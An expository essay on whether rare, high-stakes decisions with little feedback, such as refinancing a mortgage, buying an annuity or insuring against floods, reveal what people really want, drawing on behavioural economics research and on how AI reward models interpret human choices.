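# Rare, high-stakes decisions with little feedback as evidence of what people want

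## When does a choice show what a person wants?

Most people take out a mortgage, turn a pension into income or buy a major insurance policy only a few times in their lives, and they seldom learn whether another option would have been better for them. Economists treat these choices, much like weekly shopping, as evidence of what people want. AI developers make a similar inference when they train models on human judgements. The strength of this evidence depends on how people arrive at the choice.

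An American homeowner with a 30-year, $200,000 mortgage at a fixed rate of 6.5% might keep it when rates fall to 4.5%, even though she could refinance, which means replacing the old loan with a new one at the lower rate. Keys, Pope and Pope (2014), in *Failure to Refinance*, estimate that refinancing would save her over $80,000 in interest over the life of the loan, after transaction costs.

She may have a good reason. If she plans to move next year, the up-front costs could exceed her savings. If her credit has worsened or her house has lost value, lenders may refuse her, in which case she never had the choice. Or she may simply not have looked. A nonprofit lender in Chicago had written to borrowers in roughly her position, whom it had already approved for a cheaper loan. After the offer expired, Keys and colleagues and the lender surveyed households that had not taken it up, and 32 answered.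 Up to a quarter had never opened the letter. Of those who had, just over a third meant to call the loan officer and never did, and another third thought the savings too small. Only that last group seems to have weighed the offer and turned it down, and some of them may have miscalculated. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the same inaction can have quite different causes.

### Revealed and welfare-relevant preference

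A person's revealed preference is the ranking of options that would make her observed choices the best available to her. By this definition, the homeowner prefers the old loan despite its higher payments. Her welfare-relevant preference is the ranking that reflects her actual interests. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call this second ranking "normative preference" in *How are Preferences Revealed?* and observe that economic policy analysis almost always assumes the two are identical.

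There are serious arguments for the assumption. In a 2016 paper on welfare and behavioural economics, the economist Douglas Bernheim breaks it into three premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern our judgements, and we choose in order to benefit ourselves. The first premise rests on the liberal idea that my life is mine to judge and on the fact that nobody else can feel what I feel. Together, the premises let an observer settle what looks like a matter of opinion, such as whether someone is better off with a salad or a sandwich, by checking which one she would pick. An economist who drops the premises needs some other authority on what is good for people, and the obvious alternative is the economist's own judgement.

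Bernheim keeps the first premise but narrows it. People make direct judgements about things they care about for their own sake, and indirect judgements about the means of getting them. In his example, a woman chooses between a closed red box of apples and a closed yellow box of pears, but misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. She likes bananas best and pears least, so she takes the yellow box. Her choice is a mistake by her own standards, even though nothing is wrong with her taste in fruit. Choosing a mortgage is also an indirect judgement, because hardly anyone wants an interest rate for its own sake. The homeowner wants the house, some money left at the end of the month and perhaps freedom from paperwork. Which loan gives her the best mix depends on arithmetic she may never have done.

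Even when people make no mistakes, their choices are evidence about their welfare only when combined with outside assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that even unlimited data on perfectly rational people would not show which situations make them better off. Someone who takes candy when offered candy or an apple might have been happier if offered only the apple, because the candy tempts her. Yet she might never remove the candy herself, because doing so would make her feel weak. Her choices would be the same as those of someone who just likes candy. Kőszegi and Rabin think the assumptions economists use to rule out such cases are often harmless, but no choice can confirm them.

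Bernheim also doubts that people have a finished ranking in their heads. He suspects that they weigh up the different parts of their lives only when a decision demands it, and may weigh them differently on another occasion. The preference that matters for a person's welfare would then sometimes be a range. If she would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how someone asks, its value to her lies somewhere in between. This can make it unclear which option a person prefers when the options are close in value, but it does much less to explain why anyone would overpay by tens of thousands of dollars.

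### Five warning signs

Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which revealed and welfare-relevant preferences are likely to differ.

- Passive choice: at four companies, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the retirement plan six months after hire when they had to sign up, against 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically.
- Complexity: for every ten extra funds on a retirement plan's menu, participation is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.
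- Limited personal experience: when Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and their employees lost retirement savings held in company stock, workers at other American firms did little to reduce their own holdings of employer stock.
- Third-party marketing: funds that track the same index of American shares, the S&P 500, charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and differences in service do not explain the range.
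- Intertemporal choice: someone who gives half weight to everything that is not immediate will plan to bear a cost of 4 for a later benefit of 6 (the plan is worth -2 + 3 = 1), and then refuse when the day comes (-4 + 3 = -1).

Limited experience is the most important sign for mortgages, pensions and major insurance, and also the hardest to remove. An employer can change a default overnight but can't let workers practice retirement. People learn a good deal about what suits them from the results of their choices, as when a cardholder pays a late fee and learns to pay on time. But as Beshears and colleagues point out, a worker in her forties gets no such feedback on whether she is saving too little or too much for retirement. She can watch older people, but they faced different financial conditions, and people respond far more to their own experience than to anyone else's.

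The other signs tend to accompany inexperience. Keys and colleagues note that the gain from refinancing is hard to calculate, that households have done very few such transactions, and that the benefits build up over years while the costs and hassle come first. Passivity also plays a part, because a borrower who does nothing keeps the old loan. One who does act will deal with brokers and lenders who have arranged far more loans than she has. An observer therefore can't attribute a bad refinancing decision to inexperience alone.

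People can be inexperienced at a choice for more than one reason, because rarity, high stakes and poor feedback are separate properties. (Feedback here means information after a choice that shows whether another option would have been better.) A tourist who picks one of two queues at a museum she will visit once makes a rare choice, but little is at stake and she can watch the other queue move. A fish wholesaler who commits much of her firm's cash at auction every morning has high stakes, constant practice and good feedback, since by evening she can tell from resale prices and rivals' purchases whether she should have bid differently. Someone who takes a cheap vitamin pill each day chooses often and risks little, but may never find out whether the pill does anything. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the likely quality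 of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's opportunity to learn its regularities. The vitamin taker has plenty of repetition but almost no such opportunity, and someone choosing a pension payout has neither.

### Noise and bias

To say how much a choice reveals, one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the logit choice rule, in which people pick the better option more often the larger its advantage:

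P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(U_A - U_B)))

U_A and U_B stand for how well each option serves the person. The number β, called choice precision, measures how closely her choices follow her interests. When β is zero, she is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows, she becomes closer to certain to choose the better one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) links the rule to the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom and describes it as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning, where it is called Boltzmann rationality.

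Suppose a person picks A over B. One option is better by 1 unit, and an observer initially thought each was equally likely to be the better one. The observer should compare how likely the person was to pick A if A is better with how likely she was to pick it if B is better. The choice is weak evidence that A is better if these two probabilities are almost equal.

| | Picks A if A is better | Picks A if B is better | Correct odds that A is better | Odds read by an observer who assumes no pull |
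|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3, no pull | 95.3% | 4.7% | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| β = 0.2, no pull | 55.0% | 45.0% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| β = 3, pull of 2 towards A | 99.99% | 95.3% | 1.05 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

The first two rows differ only in noise, meaning random error that is as likely to favour one option as the other. Noise weakens evidence, but more data can make up for it. Fifteen independent choices of A at β = 0.2 multiply up to the same 20 to 1 that a single choice gives at β = 3. (For a decision people make once, the fifteen would have to come from different people with the same interests.)

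The third row adds a bias, a systematic pull towards one option that does not come from the person's interests. She chooses as if A were worth 2 units more than it is, perhaps because A is what she gets by doing nothing. If A is better, its apparent advantage is 3 units. If B is better, A still appears ahead by 1, and she picks A 95.3% of the time. The observer therefore learns almost nothing from seeing her choose A, but one who doesn't know about the bias still reads the choice as 20 to 1 in favour of A being better.

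The first row has the same 95.3%, for people with no bias who really are better off with A. The two groups behave identically, so a larger sample of the same choices can't separate them. It only makes an observer who is unaware of the bias surer of a wrong answer. Noise, by contrast, only weakens the evidence. Beshears and colleagues draw the same distinction: average behaviour is informative about what people want when errors average out near zero, and misleading when they don't. They give workers' heavy holding of their own employer's stock as a likely example of misleading behaviour, since surveyed workers on average rate that stock as less risky than a diversified fund.

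Researchers who build AI systems to infer people's goals from behaviour have run into the same problem. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of how to model human investors, sorts departures from the best action into random errors and systematic deviations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) adds biases to simulated choosers and notes that their choices do not fit the logit rule at any β above zero. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming logit noise damaged the inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead, so she walks to the only reward within view and misses another farther away. An observer who assumes logit noise concludes that the reward she chose can't be much smaller than the one she never saw. An observer who reads the homeowner's inaction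 as indifference to $80,000 may be making the same error.

Standard practice in AI training carries this risk. A reward model is trained on human judgements or choices to score an AI system's outputs, and developers use those scores to train the system. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, developers typically fix β at a single value when they fit a reward model, and so treat every human error as uniform noise.

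A bias does less harm when the observer knows about it, and can even be useful. If the person in the third row picks B, she does so against the pull. She would do this 4.7% of the time if B were better and about 0.01% of the time if A were, so the odds are roughly 380 to 1 in favour of B. An observer who doesn't know about the bias would put the odds at only 20 to 1, and so underrate the best evidence available. By the same reasoning, a homeowner who gathers the documents, pays the fees and refinances has shown much more about what she wants than one who lets the old loan run. But such choices are rare. In the example, fewer than one in twenty of the people who would be better off with B pick it.

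Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, turn this idea into a method. In their hypothetical case, 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. The method assumes that a default never makes anyone less likely to choose it, and that chance decides which policy each customer meets. The 40% who opted in went against the default, so they presumably want to share their data, and the 35% who opted out presumably want privacy. Of the 75% whose choice does not depend on the default, a little over half prefer sharing. The other 25% accept whichever default they meet, so their choices don't show what they prefer. The method also assumes that people who choose the same way under both policies are choosing well, and Goldin and Reck acknowledge that this fails when people make the same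 mistake under each. A borrower who misunderstands how a mortgage works, for example, could easily make the same mistake whatever the default.

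## Do practice and high stakes make choices more reliable?

A mistake that people make regardless of the default would be less of a worry if they stopped making it after a few tries, or once enough money was at stake. Economists have long cited both practice and high stakes as reasons to trust people's choices. People choosing a mortgage or a pension payout face very high stakes but get hardly any practice, so it matters which of the two reduces mistakes.

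### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott made the best-known version of the argument from practice in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent underlying preferences but need experience and incentives to find out which actions satisfy them. Beshears and colleagues describe its three stages. At first, choices are noisy and often wrong. They then become systematic, though the chooser doesn't yet fully understand the situation. Finally, they become stable and rational, and take account of what other people are likely to do. A newcomer to auctions might bid almost at random, later adopt a rule such as bidding 10% less than she thinks the item is worth, and only after many auctions adjust her bids to what her rivals are likely to do.

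An observer who accepts the hypothesis should look mainly at the last stage. Beshears and colleagues call this approach asymptotic choice and apply it to retirement saving. Where workers have to sign up for the company plan, new hires may intend to join and keep putting it off, so early enrolment understates how many want to be in. Long-serving workers have had time to act, to copy their colleagues and to learn from their own results, and Beshears and colleagues would give their behaviour more weight. (The workers who stay for ten years may also differ from those who leave, which experience alone would not explain.)

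Some laboratory evidence suggests that practice makes choices more consistent when people see the results. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites an experiment on the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. Participants who repeated the choices and saw the results became less inconsistent, while those who repeated them without seeing the results did not. Practice may therefore not make choices more reliable when their results stay hidden.

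The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, note that it appears to protect the standard theory of choice under risk from contrary experiments, because a defender can always reply that the participants had too little opportunity or incentive to discover what they wanted. Kahneman's support for it was also inconsistent. He and Amos Tversky argued in their most famous paper that people would normally correct their departures from the standard theory when they could. But Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts that Kahneman later rejected a similar argument when Plott made it.

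Choices can become stable because a person has found what she likes or because she has stopped looking, which makes it harder to infer welfare from behaviour. Delaney and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment that gave 646 online participants a budget to spend on fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value in points, which converted into real money, but participants began with only a rough guess at that value. Buying one unit of a fruit permanently revealed its true value. Participants could also always buy bread, whose value they already knew.

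Even under these easy conditions, participants stopped learning too early. In the 20-round version, 86% bought nothing new in the last three rounds, so their behaviour looked settled. But 42% had never tried one or more of the fruits that were better than bread. Participants also undervalued the fruits they had never tried, by 15 points on average, when true values ran from 50 to 80. This happens because people buy the fruits they overrate and learn their true value, but never try the ones they underrate. Participants were less likely to learn the value of fruits that were rarely for sale, and those with shorter lifetimes learned less overall.

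The loss in earnings was modest, since participants in the longer version still earned about 90% of the maximum. The experiment rests on the assumption that people must learn their preferences by trying things, so it can't show that real tastes work this way. But it does undermine the inference from "she has stopped changing her mind" to "she has found what suits her". If a saver has kept all her money in a bank account for thirty years, her choice is stable, but an observer still can't tell how she would rank a share fund if she understood one.

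### From lunch to retirement

The game theorist Ken Binmore held that people learn with practice to avoid the errors that psychologists had found. Richard Thaler, one of the founders of behavioural economics, recalls in his book *Misbehaving* (2015) that he replied by listing purchases on a blackboard in order of how often people make them. The list began with cafeteria lunch, milk and bread, then moved through sweaters and cars to homes, careers and spouses. He put retirement saving at the far end because "barring reincarnation we do that exactly once" (quoted in A Wealth of Common Sense, *The Worst Part About Big Financial Decisions*). Thaler concluded that Binmore had it backward, because if learning takes practice, people should do better at small stakes than at large ones.

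In *Behavioral Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Thaler (2016) responded to critics he had often met in seminars. They would claim both that people get things right when the stakes are high and that they do so when they can learn, as if each point strengthened the other. But people usually make high-stakes decisions less often, so they have fewer chances to learn. A household that buys milk twice a week soon finds out how much to keep in the fridge, but nobody learns to choose a career through that kind of repetition.

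The list is an argument about opportunities to learn and contains no data on how well people do at each purchase. Its ordering also has exceptions, such as the fish wholesaler who risks much of her firm's cash every morning. A reader of A Wealth of Common Sense also objected that saving for retirement had been a series of small decisions with immediate feedback. This reader raised the contribution after each pay rise, switched to cheaper funds and watched the balance grow. People can break saving into steps like these, but a growing balance doesn't show whether the household would have been happier saving half as much or twice as much, which is what the saver would need to learn.

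### What credit-card fees teach

Credit cards are close to the best case for learning among financial products, because bills come monthly and a mistake appears as a charge on the next one. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013) tracked fees for paying late, going over the credit limit and withdrawing cash on about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank from 2002 to 2004. New holders paid about $14 a month in these fees, and the amount fell by around 75% over the first four years. Each month, 27% of new accounts were charged a late fee, compared with 7% of four-year-old accounts.

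To test whether people learned from paying fees, Agarwal and colleagues compared account holders who had paid a fee the month before with all holders of accounts the same age. Those who had just paid a fee were 40% less likely to pay a late fee or a cash fee, and 50% less likely to pay an over-limit fee, even though their group contained more forgetful people. After a late fee, holders were especially likely to pay the next bill more than two weeks early, perhaps because the fee had alarmed them.

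Paying a fee makes people less likely to pay another, but this effect shrinks by 10% to 20% a month and has almost vanished after a year. After two years, people who once paid a fee are about 20% more likely than others to pay one, because the only remaining difference is that they are more forgetful. Higher-income holders learn twice as fast as lower-income ones and forget half as fast.

If lessons about mortgages faded at the slower of those rates, a borrower would still retain only about one part in 7,000 after seven years (0.9 to the power of 84). The real loss is surely smaller, because a lesson that cost $80,000 should last longer than one that cost $35. Agarwal and colleagues also cite evidence that flood insurance purchases take about eight years to return to normal after a flood. But people often go that long between mortgages.

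Agarwal and colleagues call their results suggestive correlations because they never observed what card holders knew or were thinking about. They did check the obvious alternative explanations. Credit scores hardly change as an account ages, so new holders don't seem to be in unusual financial trouble. People also don't stop using the card after a fee. Even someone who had paid one in each of the past six months was only about 2% less likely to use the card the next month.

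A British study suggests another explanation for the decline. *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) examined some 243,000 cards that five issuers opened in 2013 and 2014. Late fees again fell steeply in the first months, but only because some people set up automatic payment after missing a bill, which all but ended their late fees. People who kept paying by hand continued to miss payments in about 20% of months. Lack of money doesn't explain this, because they had less card debt than the people who automated, and they used their cards about as much.

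Gathergood and colleagues at first presented this as evidence that consumers do not learn. Their referees replied that setting up automatic payment is a form of learning, and the final version avoids the word "learning". Gathergood and colleagues also point out that the American data come from a time before automatic payment was common, so cardholders then may really have become better at remembering. The two findings are compatible, but the British one is a problem for asymptotic choice, because an observer who trusted experienced behaviour would have to conclude that people who still pay late fees one month in five, with money available, prefer to pay them.

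Those who did respond set up automatic payment so that they no longer had to make the choice. Someone deciding on a pension payout can't do this, because she will already have made the decision by the time she learns she needed a remedy. Automatic payment may even replace a visible mistake with a hidden one. Cardholders who automate only the minimum payment and then stop checking can end up paying more interest, and Gathergood and colleagues report descriptive evidence consistent with this. Cardholders are notified when they incur a late fee, but not told how much interest they would have saved by paying more each month.

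### What learning requires

The evidence from credit cards suggests that a person needs four things to learn from her own choices. She has to face the decision again, so that she can use the lesson. She has to see an outcome soon and clearly enough to connect it with what she did. The situation has to stay similar from one occasion to the next, which is why Beshears and colleagues limit their case for long-run choices to stationary environments. And she has to know roughly what would have happened had she chosen differently. This last condition is easy to overlook with late fees, because a cardholder can easily see that she would have owed no fee had she paid on time.

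The table shows three large decisions checked against the same list. A life annuity is a contract that pays a fixed income until death in return for an upfront payment.

| | Card late fee | Mortgage | Life annuity | Disaster insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision come round again? | Every month | A few times in a life | Rarely | Every year at renewal |
| Is the outcome prompt and clear? | Yes, on the next statement | No, costs build up over years | No, it depends on how long the buyer lives | Seldom, since most years bring no disaster |
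| Does the situation stay the same? | Mostly | No, interest rates and the borrower's finances change | No, health and annuity prices change | Partly |
| Can the chooser see what the other option would have brought? | Yes | Partly | Not until death | Yes, but one year reveals little |

Of the decisions in the table, mortgages offer the most feedback, though it is still limited. A borrower who took a fixed rate can later look up what a variable rate would have cost her, but not what a lender she never approached would have offered. Even the comparison she can make may mislead her, because a fixed rate that turned out more expensive may still have been a sensible way to avoid risk.

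Someone who buys an annuity at 65, for example, will receive far less than she paid if she dies at 68 and far more if she lives to 99. Neither result shows whether buying was a good idea, because nobody knew at the time how long she would live. To judge the decision by its results, she would need to see how it turned out over many retirements, and she has only one.

Homeowners renew disaster insurance every year, but even decades of renewals teach them little about whether the price is fair or very good. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding in any year. The chance of thirty dry years is 0.99^30, or 74%, so roughly three in four owners who go without insurance will save thirty years of premiums and never have a flood. If the true risk is 2%, cover is worth about twice as much, yet the chance of thirty dry years is still 55%. For an owner who doesn't know which risk she faces, thirty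 dry years therefore favour the lower one by only 74 to 55, or about 1.4 to 1. At least one flood in that time would favour the higher risk by about 1.7 to 1.

A homeowner's insurer can quickly tell whether the yearly flood risk is 1% or 2%. Among 10,000 similar houses scattered widely enough not to flood together, it should expect around 100 floods a year at the lower risk and 200 at the higher. The seller of a product that people rarely buy often gets plenty of practice, even though each buyer gets little.

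The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when outcomes give people an accurate and timely picture of their judgement, and wicked when feedback is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is a physician who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues and was usually right, because his unwashed hands were spreading it. Feedback on going without flood insurance is misleading in a milder way, because people usually save the premium whether or not the decision was wise. More generally, a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learned about gambles by sampling outcomes gave rare outcomes less weight than people who read the odds, partly because a short run of draws often contained none.

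Poor feedback can therefore bias choices as well as make them noisy. If most people's experience favours the same option for reasons unrelated to its merits, their choices will be biased towards that option.

People could in principle learn from the experience of others, such as an uncle who bought an annuity or a neighbour whose house flooded. But these people usually describe how things turned out, not the odds they faced or the offers they refused. Even the unusually simple lesson of Enron's bankruptcy, not to keep your savings invested in your employer, had little effect on workers at other companies.

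### A month's income for the right answer

If people mostly can't practice large decisions, the high stakes may make up for it by making them more careful. Someone who is careless with a lunch order may concentrate when their house is at risk. Experimenters can test whether higher stakes reduce reasoning errors, if they can afford a prize large enough to matter.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested very large bonuses by recruiting 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Everyone first answered two questions without a bonus, then two on a different subject, with a bonus for correctly answering one that the experimenters picked at random. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) in some sessions, a normal laboratory payment relative to local living standards, and 13,000 shillings in others, or 108% of the median participant's monthly income. The laboratory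 has a rule against deceiving participants, and two-thirds of the students later recalled the bonus exactly.

The questions covered four well-known biases, two of them in both an abstract and a more familiar version.

- Neglect of base rates: 1% of women screened have breast cancer, the test flags 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't, and one woman tests positive. The chance that she has cancer is about 8%, because false alarms far outnumber true ones, but most people's answers are far higher. A second version gave the numbers as counts of women, with a diagram.
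- Failure to think through possibilities: a friend claims that every even-numbered card in his deck is green on the back, and the participant must turn over only the cards that could prove him wrong. With 3, 8, green and brown showing, these are 8 and brown. A second version asked whom to check for under-age drinking in a bar.
- Intuitive answers: a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5, though 10 springs to mind. This item comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test.
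- Anchoring: participants compared an arbitrary number, which came from their phone number and birth year, with an unknown quantity such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. They then estimated the quantity.

The larger bonus made people try harder. They spent 39% longer on each question, with increases from 24% to 52% depending on the task, while the normal bonus had made no difference to their time. The larger bonus did not have the same effect on accuracy.

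| Task | Correct with normal bonus | Correct with bonus 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, counts and diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, bar version | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. On the two abstract tasks, the results rule out gains of more than three or four percentage points. The estimates for the more familiar versions are less precise, and gains as large as 14 to 18 points remain possible. Anchoring did not change. With either bonus, raising the anchor by one point raised people's estimates by about half a point. Even with a bonus worth more than a month's income, error rates ranged from roughly 40% to 90%.

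Forecasters expected bonuses to help more than they did. Enke and colleagues showed 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how people had performed without a bonus, and asked them to predict performance with a normal bonus and with a large one. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% with the normal bonus and by another 25% with the large one. They correctly predicted that the biases would persist, but more than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error around the actual results, and nine in ten of those misses were too optimistic.

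The pattern is hard to reconcile with the logit choice rule at a fixed choice precision. If the bar question is treated as a choice between the right answer and a wrong one, a success rate of 59% corresponds to β(U_A - U_B) = 0.36. If each shilling counts equally, a prize 100 times larger should raise that value to 36 and practically eliminate errors. The observed success rate of 62% corresponds to 0.49. Money does count for less as it accumulates, but that could hardly explain so large a shortfall.

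A better explanation is that the rule assumes people have some sense of which option is better, while many participants had none or thought the worse option was better. About half of all answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test were the intuitive but wrong one. A student who is wrongly sure that the ball costs 10 shillings has more reason to give that answer when the prize goes up. Participants were generally sure of their answers, with average confidence ranging from 4.6 to 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and the bonus hardly changed this.

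Enke and colleagues suspect that people were looking at the problem the wrong way, which effort alone doesn't correct. Among people offered the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with about one percentage point more accuracy. The bat-and-ball question is an exception, but it fits this explanation because anyone who checks the obvious answer can see that it's wrong. Someone with the wrong idea about base rates has no similar way to notice the mistake. Refinancing seems closer to the base-rate case. A borrower who thinks the monthly saving is too small to bother with can recheck her sums several times without noticing that she should be adding up twenty years of savings.

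Higher stakes change behaviour in other kinds of task. Enke and colleagues cite experiments in which larger sums moved people towards the play that standard theory predicts in bargaining and other games, though these players may have fully understood what they were deciding. They also cite field studies that found biases among art buyers, loan officers, asylum judges and professional golfers, some of whom have practice as well as high stakes. Biases can therefore survive large stakes, but these studies seldom compare the same decision at small and large stakes, so they don't show how much higher stakes reduce them.

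### Time, advice and delegation

Someone who treats large choices as good evidence of what people want can fairly object that a quiz in Nairobi is a poor model of buying a house. The students couldn't ask anyone for help, while a buyer can take weeks, consult friends, compare offers and pay a professional. On this view, high stakes improve choices by leading people to use better sources of judgement, and an experiment that rules those out will miss the benefit.

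The students had up to 100 minutes, and none of them used all of it. The prospect of a month's income led them to spend an average of only 72 extra seconds per question. Perhaps they thought more effort would not help. A home buyer who thinks the same will not make much use of the weeks she has to decide either.

High stakes do not always lead people to compare offers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2015 that almost half of Americans who borrowed to buy a home had seriously considered only one lender or broker. Some of them may have been lucky or already had a good lender. But a borrower who has seen only one offer does not reveal a preference for it over the others by accepting it, however large the loan.

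Giving people information often doesn't change their decisions. Beshears and colleagues describe a two-page survey that explained to workers over 59½ how their employer would match their retirement contributions. These workers could withdraw the money without penalty, so staying out of the plan was a dominated option, meaning it left them worse off than joining, whatever happened. The choice required no view about the future and no unusual arithmetic, yet non-participants who received the explanation still didn't enrol. Workplace seminars and simpler statements of fund fees also had very little effect on investment choices. Beshears and colleagues think brief instruction achieves little but years of relevant education are a good sign of expertise. That helps the other side somewhat, though few people study for years before taking out a mortgage.

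The remaining option is to delegate the choice to an expert. A broker who has arranged a thousand mortgages has had more practice than any borrower will ever get, and a good one can spare a client an expensive mistake. But while he finds out within weeks whether the lender approved the loan and what it paid him, he seldom finds out ten years later whether a different loan would have been better for the client. His experience therefore makes him good at closing loans, but not necessarily at choosing them. When a borrower takes the loan he recommends, her choice is evidence of his judgement and incentives, and of her own interests only so far as he knew them and had reason to serve them.

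## What mistakes do people make with mortgages?

Mortgages are a good test of how well people handle a large decision because two loans on the same house differ mainly in cost, which an observer can calculate, and hardly anyone wants to pay more to borrow the same amount. If borrowers often keep or choose the more expensive loan, either they are making a mistake or that loan has an advantage its price doesn't show. Researchers have tried to find out which mostly by studying refinancing.

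### When refinancing pays

About 90% of American mortgages are 30-year fixed-rate loans. The borrower keeps the same interest rate even when market rates rise, but she can usually switch to a lower rate if they fall, by taking out a new loan and repaying the old one early without a penalty.

Switching costs money upfront, and the lower rate then saves her some each month until she moves or pays off the loan. She also gives something up. If she refinances today and rates fall further next year, she will have to pay the fees again to benefit. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, which is easy to overlook and hard to calculate. Economists long had to find the right moment by solving systems of equations numerically, until Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson (2013), in *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing*, derived a formula for it. A borrower should refinance once the market rate is below her own rate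 by at least x*:

x* = (1/ψ) × [φ + W(-exp(-φ))]

ψ = √(2(ρ + λ)) / σ

φ = 1 + ψ(ρ + λ) × (κ/M) / (1 - τ)

W is the Lambert W-function: W(z) is the number w for which w × exp(w) = z. Few calculators have it, so Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson also offer an approximation, the square-root rule:

x* ≈ √[ σκ / (M(1 - τ)) × √(2(ρ + λ)) ]

The values below come from a 2008 draft by Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson and apply to a borrower who owes $250,000 at 6% with 25 years left on the loan.

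| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M | What the borrower still owes | $250,000 |
| κ | Cost of refinancing, net of later tax deductions | about $3,976 |
| τ | Tax rate at which she deducts mortgage interest | 28% |
| ρ | Discount rate after inflation, or how much less she values money for each year she has to wait | 5% a year |
| λ | Expected rate at which the loan shrinks in real terms | 14.7% a year |
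| σ | Standard deviation of the yearly change in mortgage rates | 1.09 percentage points |

Refinancing costs 1% of the loan plus $2,000, or $4,500, which tax deductions reduce to about $3,976. λ is the sum of a 10% yearly chance of moving, 1.7% for repayment and 3% for inflation. The square-root rule uses the cost divided by M(1 - τ), which is 3,976/180,000 = 0.0221. Then √(2 × 0.197) = 0.628, and 0.0109 × 0.0221 × 0.628 = 0.000151. Its square root is 0.0123, so she should wait until rates fall by 1.23 percentage points. The exact formula gives 1.39 points, so she should refinance at about 4.6%.

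A simpler and more popular rule is to refinance as soon as the expected savings cover the fees. For this borrower, that happens when rates have fallen only 0.44 points, to about 5.6%. But someone who refinances then gains nothing, and gives up the chance to wait and pay the fees once for a much bigger cut. Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson estimate that a borrower with a new $250,000 loan who follows the break-even rule should expect to lose about $49,000 in today's money compared with one who follows the exact rule.

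The right threshold varies widely between borrowers. It is 1.93 points on a $100,000 loan, because the fixed fees matter more, and 1.07 on a $1 million loan. On the $250,000 loan, it rises to 1.61 if the borrower expects to move in about five years and falls to 0.66 if refinancing costs only $1,000. An observer who doesn't know the borrower's loan size, moving plans and refinancing costs can't tell whether a moderate delay is a mistake. The delay is more clearly a mistake for the homeowner in the earlier example, who owed $200,000 at 6.5% when the market rate was 4.5%. With the same settings, her threshold is about 1.5 points, and rates had fallen by 2 points.

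Not refinancing is often the right choice. The average 30-year mortgage rate was 7.21% in the first week of December (Associated Press, 2026, *Mortgage rates remain near 2026 high as 30-year rate stays at 7.21%*). At that rate, someone with a $250,000 loan and the settings above should refinance only if she is paying roughly 8.6% or more. Refinancing applications in the last week of November were 55% below their level a year earlier (Mortgage News Daily, 2026, *Mortgage Applications Retreat as Refinancing Slows*). A homeowner who ignores her 6.5% mortgage today is making the right choice, though perhaps only through the same inattention that would have cost her tens of thousands of dollars in 2010. Evidence of mistakes therefore has to come from periods when rates had fallen a long way.

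### One household in five

The years after the financial crisis were such a period. Keys and colleagues applied the square-root rule to about one million American fixed-rate mortgages that were active in December 2010, when the market rate was around 4.3%. Many of these borrowers could not have refinanced, because lenders had become strict and house prices had fallen, so the researchers removed, in stages, the loans of borrowers whom a lender might have refused.

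| Loans included | Share whose owners should have refinanced |
|---|---|
| All loans (about 995,000) | 41.2% |
| Good credit score and more than 10% equity at the start | 31.1% |
| Also no late or missed payments | 27.5% |
| Also more than 10% equity in 2010, judging by local house prices | 23.4% |
| Also more than 10% equity after counting second mortgages (about 376,000) | about 20% |

Ineligibility could therefore explain up to about half of the apparent failures to refinance in the full sample. The true share is probably smaller, because people who look after their credit may also be quicker to refinance, and Keys and colleagues can't separate the two effects.

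The final 20% may still include some ineligible borrowers, since the records contained no current incomes or credit scores. A borrower who had lost her job could have kept up her payments but been unable to get a new loan. If this were common, more people should have failed to refinance where unemployment was high. In the quarter of counties with the most unemployment, 20.2% of creditworthy homeowners had missed the chance, compared with 19% in the quarter with the least. Job losses therefore seem to explain very little of the remaining failure to refinance.

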